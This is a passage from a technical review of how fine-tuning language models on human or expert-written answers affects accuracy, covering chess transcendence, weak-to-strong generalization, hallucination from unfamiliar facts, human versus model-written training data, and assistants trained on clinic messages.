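To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters from scratch on written records of chess games from Lichess, without giving them the board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. At temperature 1, they did not play better than those players. For the 1000 model, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per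 position, and most of the benefit came from large gains in a few positions. This is the expected result if weak players mostly play sensibly and blunder in different ways.

The 1500 model did not surpass its sources at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were too uniform. In positions common enough to compare, the players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose. The researchers' explanation is that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Three models are too few to establish this, and the measure of variety leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. But if the explanation is right, experienced professionals may be more like the 1500 players. They have already stopped making many of their individual blunders, so a larger share of their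 remaining errors may be ones their colleagues also make.

These chess models also had no earlier skill to lose, whereas a generalist assistant may already be able to name the current drug before fine-tuning on the transcripts.

### Scattered and consistent errors

Some of the same researchers then tested the idea with facts the model could not have learned in pretraining. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts a mixture of true and false versions, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small pretrained model, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made different errors on the rest, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

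Abreu and colleagues also describe a way for a model to do well when most people are wrong about a subject, which is for those who know it to write more about it. For two experts a and b, they show that surpassing both requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected reward on question x, and g is the probability that the training answer to x came from that expert. On the whole, the better expert on a question has to be more likely to have answered it. A hospital would meet this condition if it sent questions about joints to its rheumatologists, but not if it gave each message to whoever was on duty. In the simulations, accuracy came close to 100% with enough experts, even if each knew only a small part of the network. But Abreu and colleagues appear to have drawn each expert's false facts at random, so the simulations don't test what happens when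 most experts share a misconception.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared random and consistent errors by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors answered 52.8% of new problems correctly under greedy decoding, compared with 35.5% for models trained with the consistent rule.

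Part of that gap arises because random errors divide their half of the probability among many answers. Krestnikov tested whether this explained the whole gap by adding up the probability of every wrong answer that his error generator could produce. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution had about 55% to 57% of the total against random errors and about 50% against the false rule. These models therefore favored the correct solution slightly over random errors but not over the consistent errors of the false rule, although one false rule of a different design did lose some probability.

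He also varied how common the false rule was. When it produced 60% of the solutions, the models gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of comparisons. At 80%, they did so in 90%. The models therefore favored the correct answer less often than it appeared in the data. By the simple arithmetic, they should never have favored it, but they sometimes did, probably because small models estimate the split imprecisely. This is one author's work on formal mathematics, and the results could differ for medical text.

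The errors in these experiments were artificial, but people share biases too. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which undergraduates sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them, because people tend to answer "no" when "yes" is rarely right. Taking a majority vote of three, five or seven students made the miss rate higher still. If each person misses a cell with probability m, a majority of three misses it with probability

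m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

which is larger than m whenever m is above one half. A cell that 70% of people miss is missed by 78% of three-person majorities. In nearly all the other conditions, where individual error rates were below one half, voting reduced errors. The students were not experts, but researchers have found the same bias in radiology tasks.

In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues found that two changes each reduced the number of cancerous cells that labellers missed. One was to raise the share of cancerous cells to 50% in the practice images that came with feedback, while keeping it at 20% in the images to be labelled. The other was to ask for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. After a statistical correction of the pooled probabilities, image classifiers trained on the labels also detected the rare cells better. Ordinary transcripts often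 record only the equivalent of a yes-or-no answer, so a doctor who thinks a cell is 30% likely to be cancerous may be recorded as simply calling it healthy.

### Strong models trained by weaker supervisors

An assistant that already knows more than the transcripts could, in principle, recognise some of their errors and learn around them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by fine-tuning strong models on the labels of much weaker ones. The strong models came from the GPT-4 family and were only pretrained, not assistants. The measure was the performance gap recovered:

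PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same student would score 90% if trained on true labels, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies the supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0.

The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually closed only about a tenth of it.

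The students still copied many of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so some of the agreement must have been on wrong answers. (If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 75% of the time, at least 15% of all answers are shared mistakes.) When the student was far stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have added about 15 percentage points to the performance gap recovered (PGR), but finding the peak required the true labels. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones.

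Burns and colleagues found that the type of error in the training labels made a large difference. They built several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. When the errors were random, students improved throughout training. When all the errors fell on the longest questions, students quickly learned the pattern. In an extreme version, the researchers wrote the supervisor's label into each question, which made it easy to copy, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

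That version may be closer to expert transcripts than the main experiment is. A small model's mistakes are odd and hard to predict, but human mistakes may be less so for a language model pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than their student models imitated the errors of small models.

Theoretical work gives the same reason for concern. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse a student that can represent only certain patterns and fits them to the supervisor's labels by least squares. Its squared error is

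A + ‖Pe‖²

where A is the error that would remain after training on perfect labels, e is the supervisor's error and P keeps the part of e that the student can represent. The student filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but one leaves the student with an error of 3 and the other with 6. The formula doesn't cover the fine-tuning of a language model. Its logic suggests little protection, however, because a large language model can represent almost any consistent habit that shows up in text.

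*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) collects explanations for how a student can outperform its teacher, including greater capacity, stronger regularisation, and stopping training before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines complementary knowledge, meaning what each model knows that the other doesn't, as an explanation for how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% after training on a teacher with 70%. If the student is already right about most of what the teacher knows and about much else, it has less to learn from the teacher and more correct answers to lose. A strong medical assistant trained on hurried clinic replies could be in that position.

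Several methods reduce the copying. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. But when copying was trivially easy, PGR was only about 5% even with this method.

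Other methods try to identify the bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) learns from a model's internal activations which weak labels to trust. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that removing doubtful examples can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student worse at hard ones. They improved the questions along with the labels and on some models recovered the whole gap. *REALM* (2026) requires only a record of who wrote each label. It estimates each annotator's expertise by treating a label as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess. That assumption fits independent mistakes, but if 60% of doctors prescribe the outdated drug, such a method would probably rate those doctors as the more expert ones.

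In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic set AI agents to work on the problem. Two of the human researchers had spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. Several of their methods compared each weak label with a signal from inside the strong model and gave the label less weight where the two disagreed. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which a clinic without a set of known correct answers couldn't do. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it produced no improvement beyond noise. They attribute this to how they elicited the model's own judgment, which gave a signal too weak to correct the labels.

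A high PGR doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning improved the student, because the formula omits the student's score before fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues compared scores before and after fine-tuning in one experiment on chess puzzles, where all the answers were correct. Models fine-tuned only on easy puzzles improved on average but did slightly worse on the hardest ones. Fine-tuning on routine clinic messages might have a similar effect, even if the messages contain no errors.

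### Steps that nobody writes down

A model sampled at temperature 1 will still sometimes give a warning that appears in 22% of replies. But changing the temperature can't restore a check that every doctor makes silently, because that check appears in none of the transcripts.

Researchers who design training for people address this problem with cognitive task analysis. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* describes it as a way to study the reasoning and decisions behind skilled work, including decisions that an observer can't see and the concepts on which experts base their strategies. For example, a radiologist may compare a spot on a new scan with an old scan before dismissing it, but write only that the spot is benign. An interview could recover that comparison, and a demonstration that included it would teach a model more than the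 report alone.

### Copied bugs and the origin of an error

Researchers can measure copying directly in computer code, because public records preserve both the mistake and its correction. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models the code that came before each of 546 real bugs in open-source Java projects. They then compared the next line each model wrote with the original bug and the later fix. On average, each model produced about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. Of the buggy lines, 44% were identical to the historical bug, compared with 83% for GPT-4o. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) found that Codex and similar models avoided some simple bugs but reproduced known ones up to twice as often as the known correct code.

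In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a programmer wrote p1 instead of p2, and GPT-3.5 made the same substitution. The programmer's error looks like an independent slip. Such slips cancel out only if enough other people have handled the same situation correctly, and few people write any particular line of a particular program. A doctor's slip about a rarely used drug could survive for the same reason. The 44% may overstate memorisation, because a line with only two plausible versions has only one likely mistake, and the preceding code may lead any writer to make it.

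Guo and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, so the bugs came from earlier training. A medical assistant's errors can also come from earlier training. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), pretrained models repeat errors from their training text, and post-training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions. So a mistake that appears in both the transcripts and the tuned model may not have come from the transcripts. The transcripts could also have restored a misconception that post-training had suppressed.

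In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), every failure observed in the tuned advisor also appeared in its machine-generated training answers. Those answers are enough to explain the failures, but they haven't been proven to be the cause. The paper proposes a test, not yet run when it was written, that would compare the error rates of the base and tuned models on questions whose nearest training examples are known to be correct. If fine-tuning raises the error rate on these questions too, correcting the transcripts won't be enough. If it raises the rate only where the examples are wrong, the examples are the cause.

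## Experiments that vary who wrote the training answers

If an expert's answers harm a model because the expert knows or sees things that the model doesn't, training the same model on another writer's answers to the same questions should do less harm. Researchers have tested this in several experiments, mostly by comparing answers written by people with answers written by a language model. Training on the human answers usually produced the worse model, even when those answers contained no errors. But few of the human writers were practising professionals, and researchers disagree about why the human answers led to worse results.

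### Human answers and the model's own

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 70B, which had only been pretrained, on 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a public collection of chatbot prompts and replies. The human writers were volunteers, not experts in the subjects they wrote about. One version learned from the best human reply to each instruction. Another learned from replies that the pretrained model wrote after seeing five human replies to similar instructions in its prompt. A third learned from the model's own replies for instructions that called for facts and from the human replies for the rest.

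Each version then wrote biographies of 183 people. Lin and colleagues scored the biographies with FActScore, which splits a text into individual claims, checks each against Wikipedia and gives the percentage that are correct. To measure instruction-following, they had GPT-4 compare each version's replies to 805 other prompts with those of the version trained on human answers.

| Training answers | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography | Preferred to the human-trained version |
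|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model, five examples in the prompt) | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 | – |
| Human | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 50.0% |
| The model's own | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.1% |
| Mixture | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 51.2% |

Training on human answers lowered the score from 53.1 to 44.7, but less than half of that drop came from using human answers rather than the model's own. Training on the model's own answers lowered the score by 4.6 points, and training on human answers lowered it by another 3.8. However, the model trained on human answers followed instructions slightly better than the one trained on its own answers.

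Answer length also affects the score. The human-trained version made about 19 more claims per biography than the pretrained model, and roughly 70% of the extra claims were false. A longer biography has to go beyond the best-known facts, so any training that lengthens answers will probably lower the percentage of claims that are true. On 241 other fact-seeking prompts, training on the model's own answers again led to a better score (42.0 versus 38.6), but on a third set of 141 prompts, training on the human answers scored a point higher. The training sets also differed in size, because the model supplied ten sampled answers to a factual instruction where the volunteers supplied one.

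Accuracy can fall in the next stage of training even without new human answers. Lin and colleagues trained the human-trained version further with DPO, using pairs of answers that the model had written and graded for how well they followed the instruction. The judge preferred the result to the version before DPO 73% of the time. But biographies became 22% longer, and false facts rose from 26.8 to 35.0 per biography while correct ones rose only from 21.1 to 24.6. When they started from the mixture instead and added pairs ranked by an automatic fact checker, the model produced 25.9 correct facts and 28.5 false ones, with no loss in instruction-following. Llama-2-Chat, Meta's assistant built from the same pretrained model, had 43.6 false facts per biography, more than any of these versions.

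### Correct facts that the model did not know

A pilot experiment in *FLAME* more closely resembles training on answers from an expert who has information the model can't see, such as a doctor with a patient's chart. Llama-2 7B, again only pretrained, wrote one set of training biographies using retrieved documents and another from memory. It scored 55.4 with the documents and 39.1 without them. The model being trained had no documents.

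The model scored 35.7 after SFT on the biographies written with documents and 37.9 after SFT on those written from memory. The more accurate training answers therefore produced the less accurate model, though the difference was only about two false facts per biography. The same model wrote both sets, so an unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain the difference.

The damage was much greater with DPO. When Lin and colleagues marked the biographies written with documents as preferred and those written from memory as rejected, the score fell to 23.5, with 12.7 correct facts and 34.9 false ones. When both answers in a pair came from the model's memory and the researchers used FActScore, which was also the test measure, to choose the better one, the score rose to 41.6. DPO strengthens whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. In the harmful pairs, that was probably the specific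 detail taken from the documents, which a model without documents can match only by inventing facts. The two kinds of pairs also differed in how the researchers selected them, because they used the test measure only for the second kind. A clinic that pairs a specialist's reply with the model's own draft could create the same problem if the specialist relied on a chart the model can't see.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether correct but unknown facts do harm by themselves in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a pretrained model from Google, and short questions with one right answer, such as the capital of a district. To find out which facts the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of examples, taking one greedy answer and sixteen sampled answers each time. They classed a fact as unknown if the model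 never gave the right answer. They then built training sets of equal size that contained only correct answers but had different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised everything, they did a great deal. A simple equation fitted the results well:

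Test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / all training examples) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned / all training examples)

With a training set that is half known and half unknown, the equation gives 40.6% if the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% once it has learned both. At the early stopping point, a model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of the questions that the original model had answered reliably. By the end of training, it answered only 55.8% of them correctly. A model trained for just as long on well-known facts still got 98.4% right.

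A developer who makes only a few passes through a large set of transcripts may avoid most of this damage. But a fact that recurs in thousands of replies gets far more training than one that appears once, so the number of passes alone doesn't reliably predict the damage. The most useful training facts in this study were those the model already got right some of the time, which suggests selecting transcripts according to what the model knows.

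### Forgetting or learning to guess

As discussed earlier, Schulman argued that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to answer even when it has no basis for the answer. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports this. When a model was asked about things it didn't know, its wrong answers tended to resemble the training answers to unfamiliar questions. Developers can therefore make a model more likely to say "I don't know" by changing those training answers to "I don't know".

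Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a different cause for part of the damage in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the earlier experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts that were not in the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed near its peak.

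They then taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With 10,000 invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 percentage points for the plausible names and 2.1 for the codes. Names that were part city and part code caused a drop between the two. With a million places, the drop was 39 points for the plausible names and no more than 4 for the codes. These differences suggest that the model wasn't simply learning to guess. All the places were equally unknown and the model learned them all, so guessing should have done similar harm with both kinds of name.

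Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's factual memory as a store in which similar subjects overlap. When the model learns a new fact, the score of a possible answer y to an older question changes by approximately

η · ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, k_new and k_old are the model's internal representations of the two subjects, u_y and u_new are the output directions for answer y and the new answer, and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece because the model represents the two names similarly. The code's representation is too unlike Milan's to have much effect. The formula is a simplification that predicts which facts will suffer more, but not how large the loss will be.

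These results don't rule out Schulman's explanation. Kaplan and colleagues counted an error as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the question correctly, so their test couldn't show whether the model had also become more likely to invent answers to questions it could never answer. Both effects could occur in a medical assistant. If the loss of existing knowledge carries over to medicine, training on a rarely used drug could do the most harm to the model's knowledge of drugs with similar names.

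The forgetting was largely avoidable. Adding a penalty for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model reduced the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. The drop was also much smaller with ordinary training data. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, standard SFT lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while SFT with the penalty raised it to 85.2%.

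### Mathematical solutions by people and by models

Human-written answers have often done worse in mathematics too, where unfamiliar facts are a less plausible explanation because a solution depends mainly on reasoning. In an early example from Google DeepMind, *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023), PaLM 2 models wrote 32 solutions to each of thousands of competition problems. The researchers kept up to ten solutions per problem that had the right final answer and fine-tuned the pretrained model on them. It did better than the same pretrained model fine-tuned on the human solutions supplied with the problems.

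Comparing ten model-written solutions per problem with one human solution is unfair, so Singh and colleagues also compared the two sources on about 5,000 problems, using one solution per problem from each. Training on the model-written solutions still gave better results. Solutions written by the large version of PaLM 2 also trained the small version better than the human ones did. Singh and colleagues suggested that the model-written solutions were closer to what the models would have written anyway.

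For a later experiment, reported in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) recruited writers who were much closer to being experts. They were former mathematics competitors who had become students, professors and engineers. These recruits solved 50 problems and wrote down their thinking in far more detail than is usual in a textbook. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, on these solutions and on solutions to the same problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length. The test was 256 recent competition problems, with 64 attempts at each.

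| Training solutions | Number | Average length in tokens | Correct on a single attempt | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (20 QwQ solutions in the prompt) | – | – | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| Human, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Human, fourth version, edited by a language model | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
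| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

After training on the human solutions, the model performed about as well as it had before training with examples in its prompt. The writers revised their solutions three times, first marking false starts with phrases such as "But wait...", then adding simpler special cases, and finally rearranging the steps into the order in which someone might discover them. None of these revisions raised the model's single-attempt score above what it achieved with the first version.

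Du and colleagues suspect that the human set was harder to learn from because its writers had different styles. Results improved after a language model edited the solutions, which fits this explanation because the editing made the solutions more uniform. The set had only 50 examples, though, and such differences may matter less in a set of thousands. Clinic transcripts also come from many writers, but there are usually far more of them.

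Training on fifty QwQ solutions with wrong final answers gave 21.2%, about the same as training on correct ones, so correctness wasn't what made QwQ's solutions useful. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results with smaller models. Gemma-2-2B, which was only pretrained, solved 17% of 500 competition problems after training on correct human solutions, 19% after training on a larger Gemma model's solutions with wrong final answers, and 23% after training on that model's correct ones. It had already solved 17% when given four worked examples in the prompt, so training on the human solutions gave no improvement over that.

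Many of the wrong solutions contained only a small mistake, which explains how a model could learn from them. When Chandra and colleagues trained the model on solutions that were flawed throughout, accuracy dropped to 8%. On a number puzzle that requires an exact sequence of operations, the same model scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. Errors matter, but in these experiments a correct answer from an unfamiliar kind of writer could help the model less than a slightly wrong answer from a familiar kind.

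### Wording separated from content

Human and model writers differ in several ways at once, so comparisons between them cannot show which difference matters. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) separate wording from content most clearly, in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They had GPT-4 answer each training question and then paraphrase its own answer, which gave them two sets of answers with the same meaning, one of which was more familiar to the model being trained.

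They measured familiarity by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. They trained and tested it separately on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition algebra and common-sense questions (ECQA).

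| Training answers | Arithmetic | Algebra | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 18.5% | 50.4% |
| Human | 43.4% | 20.6% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4, familiar wording | 60.0% | 30.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4, unfamiliar wording | 54.7% | 23.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4's expansion of the human answers into detailed steps | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.0% |
| The model's own answers with a correct result | 44.9% | 25.7% | 58.6% |
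| The model's own answers, minimally corrected by GPT-4 | 56.2% | 31.4% | 69.9% |

Changing only the wording of the training answers, to make it less familiar, lowered scores by 7.2 points in algebra, about three quarters of the gap between training on GPT-4's answers and training on human ones. In arithmetic, it lowered scores by 5.3 points, about a third of the gap. These fractions are rough because the human answers may not have been as unfamiliar as the paraphrases. The odd paraphrases may also have been less clear as explanations.

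Chandra and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they told a language model to paraphrase the human solutions, keeping them correct and adding no detail. Gemma-2-9B solved 37% of the problems after training on the paraphrases, compared with 30% after training on the originals. The 2B model gained 3 points, or 15 problems out of 500, but small differences are less reliable because the researchers reported the best test score reached during training. Paraphrased human programs also gave better results than the originals on all three models they tested. Familiarity is less certain to be the reason, since paraphrasing the mathematics solutions lowered their perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87.

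Another model's writing can be unfamiliar too. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a model learned better from its own reasoning than from that of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Singh and colleagues found the opposite for PaLM 2. The small version learned better from the large version's solutions than from its own, probably because the large version had solved more of the problems. A stronger model's answers can therefore be better training data even if their style is unfamiliar.

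### Length and skipped steps

Human solutions are often shorter than a model's, so missing steps could explain why models learn less from them. The expanded answers in the table test this. When GPT-4 filled in the steps of the human solutions, accuracy rose by 7.2 points in arithmetic, a little under half of the gap, but by only 1.7 points in algebra. Missing steps therefore seem to matter more in arithmetic, and wording more in algebra.

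Greater length did not help by itself. The expanded arithmetic answers averaged 315 tokens but gave a worse result than GPT-4's direct answers, which averaged 180. In algebra, asking GPT-4 to work step by step lengthened its answers from about 330 tokens to 450 and lowered the trained model's accuracy from 30.2% to 23.9%. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, the human solutions were nearly as long as QwQ's but far less useful. Even QwQ solutions averaging 2,421 tokens, shorter than any version of the human ones, gave 19.7%. In *FLAME*, by contrast, length was part of the problem, because longer biographies gave the model more opportunities to invent facts.

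Omitting some steps from training solutions does no harm. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) found that many transitional steps are redundant because a pretrained model can infer them from the surrounding steps. A model can't infer a step that depended on information it doesn't see, such as a result in a patient's chart.

A person who has already solved a problem may also leave out the search for the solution. According to Du and colleagues, human writers often state a conclusion before the steps that support it, because they solved the problem informally before writing it up. Their volunteers tried to put the search back, without success. Removing phrases such as "but wait" from QwQ's solutions made almost no difference (18.7% versus 19.3%), so the human versions lacked something other than these phrases.

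In the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, a model wrote shorter and more confident solutions after seeing the answer, which shows how much can be lost when a writer no longer has to search for it. Most expert transcripts contain no record of that search. Developers often fine-tune reasoning models on datasets that have answers but no reasoning, and the models can then lose their explicit reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) is named after this loss.

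### Damage to other skills, and human answers that helped

Training on human answers improved Mistral's performance on the task it was trained for in all three subjects in the table, but it did damage in other subjects. After training on the human explanations for common-sense questions, Mistral's accuracy in arithmetic fell from 41.3% to 25.8%. The accuracy of Llama-2-13B-Chat, which was also already an assistant, fell from 35.0% to 13.2%. When Ren and colleagues trained the same models on GPT-4's explanations instead, the models scored 46.2% and 37.9% in arithmetic, slightly higher than before training. A clinic could miss this kind of loss, which later sections discuss as forgetting, if it tested its assistant only on the kind of message in its training data.

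Human answers can also be better training data than the model's own. Mistral scored 68.0% on the common-sense questions after training on human explanations, but only 58.6% after training on its own answers, even though Ren and colleagues had kept only those with the correct choice. A model can pick the right option in a multiple-choice test for a bad reason, and Mistral had done so in many of these answers. Medical training data could have the same weakness if developers kept a model's answers whenever the diagnosis matched the record.

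The last row of the table is a compromise in which Mistral wrote the answers and Ren and colleagues told GPT-4 to change only what was wrong. This largely kept the familiar wording, but GPT-4 often failed to correct the answers accurately, so some could still be wrong. Training on them still worked about as well as training on the longer answers that GPT-4 wrote itself. Doctors could correct a model's drafts in the same way, as long as their corrections rely only on information the model will have.

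*TeachLM* (2025) reports that fine-tuning leading general models on records of real teaching by practising tutors improved them on all six of the developers' measures of conversation and teaching. In small trials, team members posing as students found that the fine-tuned models talked less, asked fewer, more open-ended questions, and learned more about the student's background before starting to teach.

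That last habit is the opposite of what we would expect from the blood-test example, where a model learned from doctors who had the chart open and so asked too few questions. A likely reason is that tutors have to ask students what they already know, so the information appears in the transcript. However, the main evaluation used a model trained to act as a student, so it measured how the tutor conducted a conversation, not how much real students learned.

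## Assistants trained on clinicians' and therapists' conversations

Several teams have trained assistants on real clinic messages or recorded therapy. The models picked up the professionals' writing style, including habits that work only for someone who can place medical orders or has the patient in the room. In the one project that compared the same models before and after training, safety-net advice almost disappeared from their drafts after training. The clinicians whose replies the models trained on rarely gave such advice either, so the models became less cautious by copying them closely.

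### CLAIR-Short and CLAIR-Long

Liu and colleagues used the Vanderbilt messages described earlier to build two assistants, CLAIR-Short and CLAIR-Long. They started with LLaMA-65B, which had only been pretrained, and turned it into a basic assistant with SFT on GPT-4's answers to 52,000 general prompts. They then trained CLAIR-Short on 499,286 replies by nearly 3,000 healthcare providers, and CLAIR-Long on the same replies plus 5,000 from an online consultation platform. GPT-3.5 had rewritten those 5,000 to be more informative and sympathetic, which raised their median length from 562 to 1,243 characters.

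Four primary care physicians then rated replies to ten patient messages without knowing the source of each reply. For each message they saw three replies from CLAIR-Short and one each from CLAIR-Long, two versions of ChatGPT and the real provider. They scored their agreement with four statements about each reply's empathy, responsiveness, accuracy and usefulness as a template. The table shows which way the median ratings leaned and how many of each source's replies were among the 20 rated highest.

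| Source | Median length in characters | Empathy | Responsiveness | Accuracy | Usefulness | Among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real providers | 162 (training data) | Neutral | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | 1 of 10 |
| CLAIR-Short | 200 | Neutral | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | 3 of 30 |
| CLAIR-Long | 1,593 | Agree | Agree | Agree | Neutral | 4 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 1,591 | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree | 5 of 10 |
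| ChatGPT 4 | 2,025 | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree | 7 of 10 |

CLAIR-Short did about as well as the people it had learned from. None of the differences was statistically significant, but ten messages are too few to show that they were equally good. Liu and colleagues also report that the best of CLAIR-Short's three replies beat the provider's on nine of the ten messages. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if CLAIR-Short and the provider were equally good, the best of three replies would still beat a single one about three times in four, and would win nine or more times out of ten about a quarter of the time.

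The short replies could have received neutral accuracy ratings for being incomplete rather than wrong, because the physicians rated a single statement that the answer was clinically accurate and "soundly answers the patient's question". One reviewer called the real reply about a suspected bladder infection "too simple to be a template". The reviewers also described ChatGPT's answers to the same message as too long and too hard to read. No patients took part, so the study can't show which length they would have preferred.

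The comparison between the two CLAIR models is the best controlled because both used the same base model and were trained on the Vanderbilt replies. The rewritten replies made up only 1% of CLAIR-Long's examples from patients' conversations and perhaps 7% of the text, but its answers were eight times as long as CLAIR-Short's. A model that reproduced this mixture would write a long reply only about 1% of the time, so something else, such as the wording of the prompt or the order of training, probably determined CLAIR-Long's style. The team improved the assistant's ratings without discarding the clinic's replies.

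The study had no untuned model for comparison. The right one would have been the basic assistant after it was trained on GPT-4's answers but before it was trained on any messages from Vanderbilt. GPT-4 writes at length, so training on the clinic's replies probably shortened the assistant's answers, but it may also have taught the assistant useful things about local practice.

Liu and colleagues mention an earlier system, ChatDoctor, whose evaluation has a different weakness. Its developers fine-tuned the much smaller LLaMA-7B on 100,000 online conversations between patients and doctors. ChatDoctor scored higher than ChatGPT on similarity measures such as BERTScore, but these can't show whether its answers were better.

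### Habits learned from the clinic's replies

Some generated replies about prescriptions didn't name the drug, a habit already noted in the providers' own replies. If an assistant sent such a reply without the record system's automatic messages, the patient might not know what to pick up from the pharmacy. Liu and colleagues suggest collecting those messages along with the replies, so that the training data includes what the patient had already been told.

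In another error, one generated reply chose ciprofloxacin for a patient who was travelling to Mexico and had asked for something to take in case of diarrhoea. Liu and colleagues considered this out of line with current US travel guidance and recommended practice, which favoured azithromycin, the drug the real doctor had prescribed. In the training data, they found that some providers had recommended antibiotics outside the guideline, and that some patients had asked for a particular drug because they had taken it before or were allergic to azithromycin.

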